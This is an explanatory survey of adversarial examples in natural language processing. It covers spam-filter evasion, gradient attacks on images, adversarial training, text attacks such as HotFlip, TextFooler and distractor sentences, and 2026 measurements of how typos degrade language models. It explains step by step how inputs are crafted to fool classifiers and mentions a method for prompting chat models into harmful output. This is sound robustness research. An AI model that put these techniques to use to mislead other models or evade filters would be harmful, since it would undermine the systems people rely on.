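# Adversarial examples in natural language processing, from small perturbations to human-written inputs

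## What is an adversarial example, and where did the idea come from?

An adversarial example is an input that someone chooses in order to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, even though people can answer correctly. The best-known cases are photographs. In one, AlexNet, a neural network that classifies images, recognises a photograph of a dog. When a researcher changes the pixels by amounts too small for the eye to notice, AlexNet labels it an ostrich. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reproduces both images from the 2013 experiments that made the subject famous.

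Adversarial examples also occur in text. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, by Lowd and Meek, gives the example of a spammer who writes "vi@gra" because a filter may have learned that "Viagra" occurs mostly in spam. Readers still understand the altered word, but a filter that wasn't trained on that string has no evidence for counting it against the message.

### Spam filters as a forerunner

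In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the study of such attacks to *Adversarial Classification* by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), the earliest work they know of in the field. That paper described spam filtering as a game between a classifier (a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels) and an adversary who edits messages to get them past it. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception to date the study of such attacks from the image experiments, as many papers do.

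Spam filters were simple at the time. The most popular kind, naive Bayes, gives each word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Dalvi and colleagues set up a game in which every edit carries a penalty, and the adversary looks for the edits with the smallest combined penalty that bring the message's total under the threshold. The adversary gives up if the penalty exceeds the value of getting through, since a spammer gains nothing from a message edited so heavily that it no longer sells the product.

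Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer would have to add to a message to get it past a filter. They trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, then added words to spam without changing its original text. Random dictionary words backfired, probably because spammers were already padding their mail with them. Words that are frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam worked much better. With the best word list for each filter, adding fewer than 150 words got half of the blocked spam through. An attacker who could send test messages and see which ones the filter stopped needed to add only 30 words. In preliminary tests, retraining the filter frequently made the attack less effective.

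### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested the seemingly safe assumption that a network which recognises new photographs well will also recognise a photograph that differs imperceptibly from one it already gets right. They treated an image x as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, picked a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r for which the network f gives f(x + r) = l, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They measured the size of r by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The exact problem is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine that lowers a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the label l. The loss, which training reduces, is large when the network gives the desired label a low probability.

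The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied, and they named the resulting images "adversarial examples". Random noise is much less effective. On images of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. The search reduced accuracy to zero with changes of about 0.06.

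Some of these images also fooled networks that had not been used to find them, which is now called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 digit images into two halves and trained separate networks on each half. They made adversarial examples using a network from the first half and tested them on a network from the second, which got 5.9% of them wrong. When they scaled the same changes up to an average size of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with less than 3% for random noise of that size. So the attack depended only partly on the quirks of one network or one set of training images. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, credit Biggio and colleagues with independently finding a similar method in the same year.

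Much of the later work fixes the permitted size of the change in advance. Take an input x with the correct label y, and a model f that classifies it correctly, so that f(x) = y. An adversarial example is then any x′ that satisfies two conditions:

distance(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

The Greek letter ε (epsilon) stands for the attacker's budget. A common distance for images is the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single input value. With ε = 0.01 under this norm, the attacker can change every pixel by at most 0.01.

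### The fast gradient sign method

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ (theta) the model's parameters (the numbers set by training), and J the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓ J, has one entry per input value, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Training uses the gradient with respect to θ to change the parameters and lower the loss, whereas the attack holds θ fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1 (or 0 where the loss is flat), and multiplying by ε makes each input value move by the full permitted amount.

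With ε = 0.25, one neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten digits, and its average confidence in its predictions was 97.6%.

The explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues give for the success of so crude a step is mostly addition. Consider a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and sums the products to get a score, much as the spam filters did. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, one for each of three colours at each pixel. Suppose the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.1, and ε is 0.01. The attacker raises an input by 0.01 where its weight is positive and lowers it by 0.01 where the weight is negative. Each move shifts the score by only 0.001 on average, but all the shifts go the same way:

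0.01 × 0.1 × 3,072 ≈ 3.07

No input has changed by more than 0.01, yet if the model converts its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, a shift of 3.07 against the correct label can lower its confidence in that label from 82% to 17%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a magnitude of exactly 0.1, they typically shift the score by about 0.06. This gap widens as the number of inputs grows, so intuitions from three-dimensional space are misleading here.

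Neural networks are nonlinear, but their designers build them largely from linear or nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that this makes the networks too linear to resist adversarial perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples sit in very rare pockets scattered among ordinary images, like the rational numbers among the reals. Under the linear explanation, adversarial examples instead fill broad regions, and almost any large enough step in the right direction reaches one.

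The account also makes sense of transfer. Two models that learn the same task will end up with similar weights, so a direction that causes errors in one will tend to cause errors in the other. To check this, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a deep network and gave the same altered images to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A third, much less linear model gave the same wrong label as the deep network in 54.3% of their shared mistakes. Linearity looks like a large part of the cause, though Goodfellow and colleagues did not think it explained every error.

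### Training on the worst case

An obvious defence is to train the model on the attacks, with the correct labels attached. This is adversarial training, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it a general form. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average loss small on the worst allowed version of each example:

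minimise over θ the average of: max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

L is again the loss, δ (delta) is a change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance all those in which no entry exceeds ε. The inner maximization is an attack on the current model, and the outer step is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. Because the model changes as it learns, earlier attacks become outdated and the trainer has to keep making new ones.

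Goodfellow and colleagues had used a simple version, giving equal weight to the loss on the original images and the loss on images altered by the gradient sign method. The error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left the error at 86% or more, so the improvement came from choosing the worst direction, not from exposure to altered images alone. Mądry and colleagues trained against a stronger attack, which takes many small gradient-sign steps and moves the input back into S whenever it leaves. Their network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, was 46% accurate under such attacks.

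The method is appealing because it targets a whole class of attacks. If the worst-case loss on an example is small enough, no change within S will fool the model on that example, though this guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S. Vassilev and colleagues count adversarial training among the few defences that have remained effective, but they note that it tends to lower accuracy on unaltered inputs and that generating the attacks takes a lot of computation. They list resisting attacks without losing accuracy as an open problem.

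All of this assumes that the label y is the same before and after the change, and nobody looks at x + δ to confirm that it still fits. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the procedure to a labeller that "copies labels from nearby points". Szegedy and colleagues state outright that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image." The assumption is very safe for photographs and tiny changes to pixels, and it can hold even when the change is visible. Goodfellow and colleagues use an ε of 0.25 on handwritten digits, which is a quarter of the range from black to white, and justify it on the ground that people can still read the digits without difficulty.

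Distance, in other words, is a cheap substitute for asking people what the right answer is. It is a poorer substitute in text, where "small" is hard to define and the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Nor does the definition cover an input that has no original to be close to. The documentation of TextAttack, an open-source library for attacking language models, allows for this in *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, which treats perturbations as one kind of adversarial example and inputs that someone designs from scratch as another. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.)

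### Models, tasks and scores for text

Many experiments on adversarial text start with a model that has already learned general patterns from a large body of writing. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned mainly by predicting words hidden from it. RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019, has essentially the same design but trained for longer and on more text. Both are far smaller than today's chat models. To use one for a particular task, researchers fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on labelled examples of that task.

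In natural language inference, the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how the second relates to the first. If the premise is "A man is playing a guitar on stage", the hypothesis "A man is making music" gets the label entailment, because it follows from the premise. "The stage is empty" is a contradiction, and "The man is famous" is neutral, since the premise leaves it open. In extractive question answering, the model reads a passage and a question and picks out the stretch of the passage that answers the question. In offensive-language classification, the model only decides whether a post is offensive, although people disagree about this more often than they do about whether an image shows a dog or an ostrich.

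The usual score for tasks with fixed labels is accuracy, the share of examples that the model gets right. Accuracy can mislead when one label is rare. If 5% of posts are offensive, a model that labels every post as inoffensive is 95% accurate but catches no offensive posts. Researchers therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged posts that are offensive) and recall (the share of offensive posts that the model flags). F1 equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low whenever either precision or recall is low.

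Question answering has a word-by-word version of the same score. If the correct answer is "Marie Curie" and the model returns "physicist Marie Curie", two of the three words in its answer are correct and no reference word is missing, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Exact match is stricter and gives credit only when the whole answer matches the reference, so here it is 0.

The attack success rate is the share of a model's correct predictions that an attack turns into wrong ones. TextAttack gives an example with 200 film reviews, a model that labels each review as positive or negative, and an attack that makes small changes to the spelling of words. The model labeled 157 reviews correctly before the attack, an accuracy of 78.5%. The attack changed the prediction on 128 of those 157, a success rate of 81.5%. That left 29 correct answers out of 200, an accuracy under attack of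 14.5%. The success rate and the accuracy under attack do not add up to 100% because the success rate leaves out the 43 reviews that the model misclassified before the attack.

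## How are small perturbations made for text?

An attack on an image can shift thousands of pixels at once by amounts too small to see. Text can't be changed this way because it consists of separate characters or words, and an edit has to replace at least one of them with a different one.

A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers. But a small step along that gradient ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any word. Rounding to the nearest word usually gives back the original, and a longer step may reach a word with a different meaning. Replacing every word with a close neighbour fails too, because readers can see every change to a text and will notice when the grammar breaks (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*).

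Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) observe in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* that counting the changed words does not show whether an edit has kept the meaning of a text or reversed it.

Attacks on text search for the characters or words that most affect the model's output and change a few of them. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit text and see the model's output.

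### HotFlip

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) still uses the gradient, but to choose among real edits to the text. It attacked a neural network that reads news items character by character and sorts them into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The network labelled one item, about a South African township celebrating its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism", as world news with 57% confidence. After HotFlip changed "mood" to "mooP", the label changed to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

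To find such an edit, HotFlip represents each character as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the character actually present is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing character a with character b turns the 1 at a into 0 and the 0 at b into 1. From the gradient of the loss J, HotFlip estimates the effect of the replacement:

change in loss ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

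where x_a and x_b are the entries for the two characters at that position. Suppose the gradient at the last letter of "mood" is −0.3 for "d" and 0.6 for "P". The estimated rise in the loss is then 0.6 − (−0.3) = 0.9. This is only an estimate, because a gradient describes very small changes and a flip is a full jump from 0 to 1.

HotFlip is fast because it needs only one run of the network and one gradient computation to estimate the effect of every possible flip in the text. Without the gradient, the attacker would have to test each flip separately, and a headline of 100 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 6,900 possible flips. HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of flips, because it shifts every later character in the word by one place.

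One flip is often not enough, so HotFlip uses a beam search. It keeps the ten most promising sets of edits, recomputes the gradient for each altered text, extends each set by another edit and keeps the best ten again. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed edits to at most 10% of the characters. Each edit also had to produce a string outside the network's vocabulary, which makes it less likely that one real word turns into another. On more than 90% of the items, the search made the network give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence. When the wrong answer needed only 50% confidence, the search changed 4.2% of the characters on average.

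Adversarial training on HotFlip's edits reduced the attack's success rate from 98% to 69% and the error rate on unaltered news from 8.3% to 7.7%.

The same formula works for whole words, but it can easily pick a replacement that changes the correct label. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review raises the loss for the label "positive", but the model should then change its answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and did not replace function words such as "the". Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

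Gradient-guided swaps are still used on models newer than the classifiers they were designed for. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) groups HotFlip with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a later method that builds prompts to make chat models produce harmful output.

### TextFooler

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, replaces words and needs no gradient. The attacker submits text and reads off the predicted label and the model's confidence in it. One of their examples is a negative film review:

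"The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality."

The target here was a recurrent network, a type of model that was common before BERT. TextFooler begins by measuring how much each word matters. It deletes one word at a time and records how far the score for the correct label falls:

importance of w = score for "negative" with w − score for "negative" without w

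Suppose the network gives the label "negative" a score of 0.95, and deleting "contrived" lowers the score to 0.60. The importance of "contrived" is then 0.35. If deleting a word flips the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score, which moves such words to the top of the list. It then removes function words from the list, because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

Starting with the most important word, TextFooler does the following:

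1. It collects up to 50 near-synonyms, using embeddings built so that synonyms lie close together. Each candidate must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and equals 1 when the directions are identical.)
2. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech from the original.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and drops those for which a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, rates the new sentence as too different from the old one.
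4. It submits the surviving sentences to the target. If any of them flips the label, TextFooler returns the one most similar to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

In the example, the attack replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the network labelled the review positive. "Engineered" is arguably milder than "contrived". The next section covers whether such swaps preserve the meaning.

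Jin and colleagues also attacked BERT, which was close to the best model available at the time:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| News topics (AG's News) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Natural language inference (SNLI) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

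Most of TextFooler's effect comes from its importance ranking. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words in the short reviews but picked them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the reviews correctly. The examples transferred only moderately to other models. Two older models correctly answered 58.2% and 54.6% of the SNLI examples made against BERT. Retraining BERT with TextFooler's examples raised its accuracy under attack on the short reviews only from 11.5% to 18.7%.

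### Breeding sentences

TextFooler settles each replacement before moving to the next word, so it can miss replacements that work only in combination. Alzantot and colleagues had earlier used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and combines the better ones.

The population starts as 60 copies of the original text, each with one word replaced. To make a replacement, the algorithm picks a word at random, favouring words with many synonyms, and finds its eight nearest neighbours among word embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together. A language model is used to select the four that best fit the surrounding words. The algorithm then inserts whichever of these most increases the target model's probability for the wrong label.

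In every generation, the algorithm scores all 60 texts by that probability. If the highest-scoring text gets the wrong label, the attack stops. Otherwise, the algorithm keeps that text unchanged and creates the rest of the next generation from pairs of parents, with higher-scoring texts more likely to be chosen as parents. A child takes each word at random from one parent or the other, and then the algorithm makes one more word replacement. The attack fails if it has not succeeded after 20 generations or if it changes too many words (more than 20% for film reviews or 25% for inference).

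On 1,000 IMDB reviews that a recurrent network had classified correctly, the attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average. In one negative review, it replaced "terrible acting, terrible plot" with "horrific acting, horrific plot" and made a few similar swaps, which changed the network's prediction from negative with 78% confidence to positive with 60% confidence. Making the same kind of replacements one after another, without a population, succeeded only 52% of the time.

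For natural language inference, the attack could change only the hypothesis, and it succeeded on 70% of 500 examples. Hypotheses in that dataset average nine words, so a 25% cap lets the attack change about two words. Changing one word was sometimes enough. For example, the premise "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" supports the hypothesis that a runner wants to head for the line, but the model labeled it a contradiction when "racer" replaced "runner" in the hypothesis.

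Alzantot and colleagues then added 1,000 of their adversarial reviews to the training data. The retrained network classified those reviews almost perfectly but resisted new attacks no better than before.

Attacks can also succeed without a population of candidate texts. Jin and colleagues later reported that TextFooler had a 99.7% success rate against a recurrent network on IMDB reviews, with 5.1% of the words changed. Researchers still work on genetic attacks, and one in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 73.2%.

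### Typos and paraphrase rules

Some edits do damage even though nobody selects them for a particular text. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, scrambled the input of translation systems in four ways. Applied to the word "noise", these are:

- swapping two neighbouring letters ("nosie")
- shuffling all the letters except the first and last ("nisoe")
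- shuffling all the letters ("iones")
- replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("noide")

They also collected real spelling mistakes from Wikipedia revisions and language learners' essays, and replaced every word that had a recorded mistake with a misspelled version.

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation. Nematus, a leading system, scored 34.2 when translating clean German into English. With one pair of letters swapped in each word of four letters or more, it scored 3.4. One keyboard slip per word reduced the score to 0.6, and real mistakes, which replaced about 40% of the words, reduced it to 10.7. A spelling checker recovered only part of the loss. For French, real mistakes cut Google Translate's score from 43.3 to 16.7, and accepting the checker's first suggestion each time raised it to 21.4.

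This noise is heavy, with an error in almost every word in the artificial cases. It measures how fragile a system is on average, whereas HotFlip and TextFooler search for the most damaging edits.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for rewordings that cause a model to make errors on many inputs. They first paraphrased single sentences by translating them into other languages and back, until a paraphrase changed the model's answer. According to *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), the algorithm then generalises these changes into rules by extracting the text that changed, sometimes replacing a word with its part of speech (for instance, "what" plus any noun becomes "which" plus that noun). It drops rules that alter the meaning and picks a small set that causes many errors with little overlap. People then decide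 which of the rules expose genuine bugs.

The resulting rules look harmless. Replacing "?" with "??" at the end of a question made a question-answering model get 3% of its previously correct answers wrong. For a model that answers questions about pictures, replacing "color" with "colour" made 2.2% of the correct answers wrong, and four such rules together made more than 10% wrong. Replacing "movie" with "film" changed a sentiment classifier's prediction on 2% of reviews.

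Bugs this regular are easy to repair. Ribeiro and colleagues applied the accepted rules to the training data and retrained. The picture model's error rate on reworded versions of questions it had originally answered correctly fell from 12.6% to 1.4%, and its ordinary accuracy did not change significantly.

### Distracting sentences

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a sentence to the end of a paragraph without changing the original text. They used SQuAD, an extractive question-answering dataset built from Wikipedia paragraphs. One question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer is John Elway. They added a sentence saying that a quarterback named Jeff Dean wore number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. A strong model that had originally answered correctly changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

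Their main method, AddSent, builds such a sentence from the question. It first changes what the question asks by swapping nouns and adjectives for antonyms, and names and numbers for similar ones. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution. AddSent then picks a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the true one, here "Central Park", and uses about 50 rules to combine it with the altered question into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and three other crowdworkers reject sentences that are still ungrammatical or that contradict the true answer. AddSent tries the remaining versions, at most five, and keeps the one on which the model scores worst.

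Across sixteen published models, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Choosing the worst of several sentences accounts for only part of this drop, because the average still fell to about 47 when Jia and Liang added one approved sentence at random, without querying the model.

A cruder method, AddAny, appends ten words without regard for grammar. It starts with random common words and goes through the positions one at a time. At each position, it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever word lowers the model's expected score most. The resulting gibberish reduced the average F1 of four models to 6.7.

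People did much better. Their F1 was 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 89.2 with a randomly chosen distractor. It fell to 79.5 under the full AddSent procedure, partly because AddSent also takes the worst human result from up to five versions, and with five tries, somebody is likely to make an unrelated mistake.

Jia and Liang saw this as a different weakness from the one that pixel noise exposes. A model is oversensitive if it changes its answer because of an unimportant difference such as a typo, and overstable if it fails to distinguish inputs that differ in important ways, as when it accepts a sentence about NBC as an answer to a question about ABC. The distractor is also a much looser kind of perturbation than a typo, because it adds a new claim to the passage and only has to leave the correct answer unchanged.

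### How much do small edits disturb language models in 2026?

All the models above date from 2019 or earlier. Today's language models handle misspelled questions well enough in everyday use, but measurements from 2026 show that typos still lower their accuracy.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put one typo into each of 10% of the words in a prompt, choosing the words at random. The typo was either a neighbouring key or a swap of two adjacent letters. They averaged accuracy over four sets of questions, covering reading comprehension, everyday physics, plausible continuations of a text, and school mathematics:

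| Model | Clean text | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-5.4 more vulnerable, which is surprising because reasoning gives a model more chances to correct a typo. Filler such as "um" and "you know" did almost no harm to the four smaller models tested in detail.

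Scores fell most in mathematics. Swapping letters in the school problems lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score from 84.5% to 56.9%. Some of that drop may not reflect a weakness in the model. Zhu and colleagues found that damaged numbers accounted for most of the failures on these problems, and if an edit turns 48 into 84, no reader could recover the intended answer.

Typos probably cause errors by changing how text is tokenised. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and a common word is often a single token. "Problem" misspelled as "porblem" breaks into unfamiliar fragments. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that changing one character disturbs the sequence of tokens far more than dropping a whole word does. Zhu and colleagues found that fragmentation was the best single predictor of which correct answers would turn wrong. But fragmentation probably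 explains much of the effect rather than all of it. In their controlled comparison on mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 64.2% with keyboard typos and 66.2% with harmless padding of the same length, which fits the theory. However, it was 68.2% with swapped letters, which fragment words just as much as keyboard typos do.

Lighter noise does less damage, though the amount varies widely between models. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that typos in 5% of the words of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. GPT-5-thinking-nano lost accuracy even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos.

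Within some groups of models, larger models handle typos better. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), severe typos, affecting 20% of characters, changed 16% of the decisions of Tev1-0.8B and 6% of those of the larger Nimble-9B. But size alone is a poor guide to how well a model handles typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 models on recognising what a user wants from a short request. Typos lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 1.3 percentage points and that of the other competitive models by between 6.9 and 26. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which is about the same size and was the most accurate on clean text, lost nearly nine times as much as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These figures come from a single random set of typos, so the exact ranking may not hold.

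Rewording a question now lowers models' scores much less than typos and similar edits do. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied several kinds of edit to six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop within each kind. Edits to words, such as typos, extra spaces, and splitting or merging words, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, while paraphrases lowered it by 0.4. For Qwen 3 32B the figures were 7.5 and 0.5. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, was more sensitive to rewording, dropping 9.3 points with word edits and 5.7 with paraphrases. GPT-4o generated the paraphrases, which were not designed to cause errors, and Romanou and colleagues note that its standardised wording may even have made some questions easier. Ribeiro and colleagues, by contrast, kept only the paraphrases that caused errors.

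Appended sentences also affect models much less than they used to, at least when they are merely irrelevant. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, such distractors changed accuracy by at most 4 points in any model. Jia and Liang's test was harder because they designed their sentences to resemble the question.

Random edits don't show what a determined attacker could achieve. Tamber and colleagues tested this on three models that score text: a search engine's retriever built on BERT, a reranker built on Qwen3-0.6B that reorders search results, and a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B that rates chatbot answers. The attacker edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, or a bad answer until it outscores a good one. Each attack ran for up to 512 steps and could test 256 variants at each step.

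Nearly all the attacks succeeded under those conditions. Against the reward model, crude edits (inserting, deleting or swapping characters, and duplicating, deleting or reordering words) had a success rate of 93%, compared with 95% for HotFlip's gradient-guided swaps and 99% for replacements that a language model proposed to fit the context. The attacks took an average of 98, 94 and 49 steps respectively, counting each failure as 512. Tamber and colleagues chose this large budget because a smaller one can make a model look more robust than it is. But dozens of successive edits to one answer change it far more than the single changed letter in "mooP".

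## Do small changes to a text keep its meaning?

An automatic attack counts as a success when the model's answer changes, on the assumption that the correct answer has not. According to one film review, the filmmakers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler, the synonym-swapping attack described above, changed the end of the sentence to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT changed its label from positive to negative. Most readers would probably also call the new sentence negative. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give this example and another, in which "hardly memorable" became "just memorable".

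Success rates therefore depend on whether the adversarial examples are valid. An example is valid if its assigned label is correct and it reads as acceptable language. Suppose an attack changes a model's answer on 90 of 100 reviews, but the edits reversed the sentiment of 30 of those 90. The model has made only 60 errors, so a success rate of 90% overstates its weakness. Such cases are likely to be common, because reversing a text's meaning reliably changes an accurate model's answer.

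### Four kinds of constraint

Since readers can see every change to a text, Morris and colleagues replaced the idea of an invisible change with four kinds of constraint, and illustrated each with a version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that breaks it:

| Constraint | Requirement | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The text keeps its meaning | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
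| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
| Overlap | Few characters differ from the original | "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" |
| Non-suspicion | Readers do not suspect an alteration | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

The semantics constraint is meant to keep the correct label the same, and it usually does. It fails when the task is to distinguish modern English from Early Modern English, because replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

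Morris and colleagues then checked whether TextFooler and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues met these constraints, as both were meant to. They showed crowdworkers the original and altered texts side by side and asked how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They set the pass mark at 4, but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked instead how similar two texts were, but people tend to call texts similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ.

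An automatic grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". When crowdworkers saw a mixture of real and altered short reviews, they told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### What happens when the rules are strict

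To see how much of TextFooler's success came from loose rules, Morris and colleagues built a version with the same search and stricter filters. They surveyed people to find out how close two words, or two sentences, had to be before the average reader agreed that the meaning was the same. This led them to require a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between whole texts. They also rejected any swap that introduced an error the grammar checker could detect. The attack's success rate against BERT collapsed:

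| Task | TextFooler | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Inference (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Inference, mixed genres (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

On the three sets of reviews, ratings for preserved meaning rose to about 4. The two similarity rules caused nearly all of the drop in success rate. Removing the rule for swapped words raised the success rate back to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar checker raised it by less than two percentage points.

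BERT looks fairly robust to synonym swaps on these figures, but the strict filters probably reject some swaps that readers would accept, so the true rate of valid attacks may be higher. Some of the surviving attacks are clearly valid. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" flipped BERT's label.

The experiment also showed that TextFooler's reported advantage over the genetic attack came from its looser constraints. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for their genetic attack. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same constraints on short film reviews, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose constraints and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. But it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

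### What readers made of nine attacks

In a much larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 people assessed over 3,000 original and altered texts. The altered texts came from nine word-replacement attacks on models that classify film and business reviews as positive or negative. In the main part of the questionnaire, each participant read five altered texts and five unrelated originals in random order, labelled each one, and said whether a computer had altered it.

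Participants gave 28.14% of the altered texts a different class from the original. They mislabelled 11.22% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks raised the rate of disagreement by about 17 percentage points.

The average combines very different results for different attacks. For two of them, BAE and CLARE, participants chose the original label only 55.4% of the time, little better than chance. Both attacks find replacements with a masked language model, which predicts what word could fill a gap in a sentence. If "good" is removed from "The film was good", "bad" fits the gap as well as "great" does. For four other attacks, including TextFooler and a faster version of the genetic attack, participants chose the original label for 84% to 88% of the texts, which is not significantly below the rate for unaltered reviews. This is roughly in line with the 92.3% that Alzantot and colleagues found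 with 20 volunteers.

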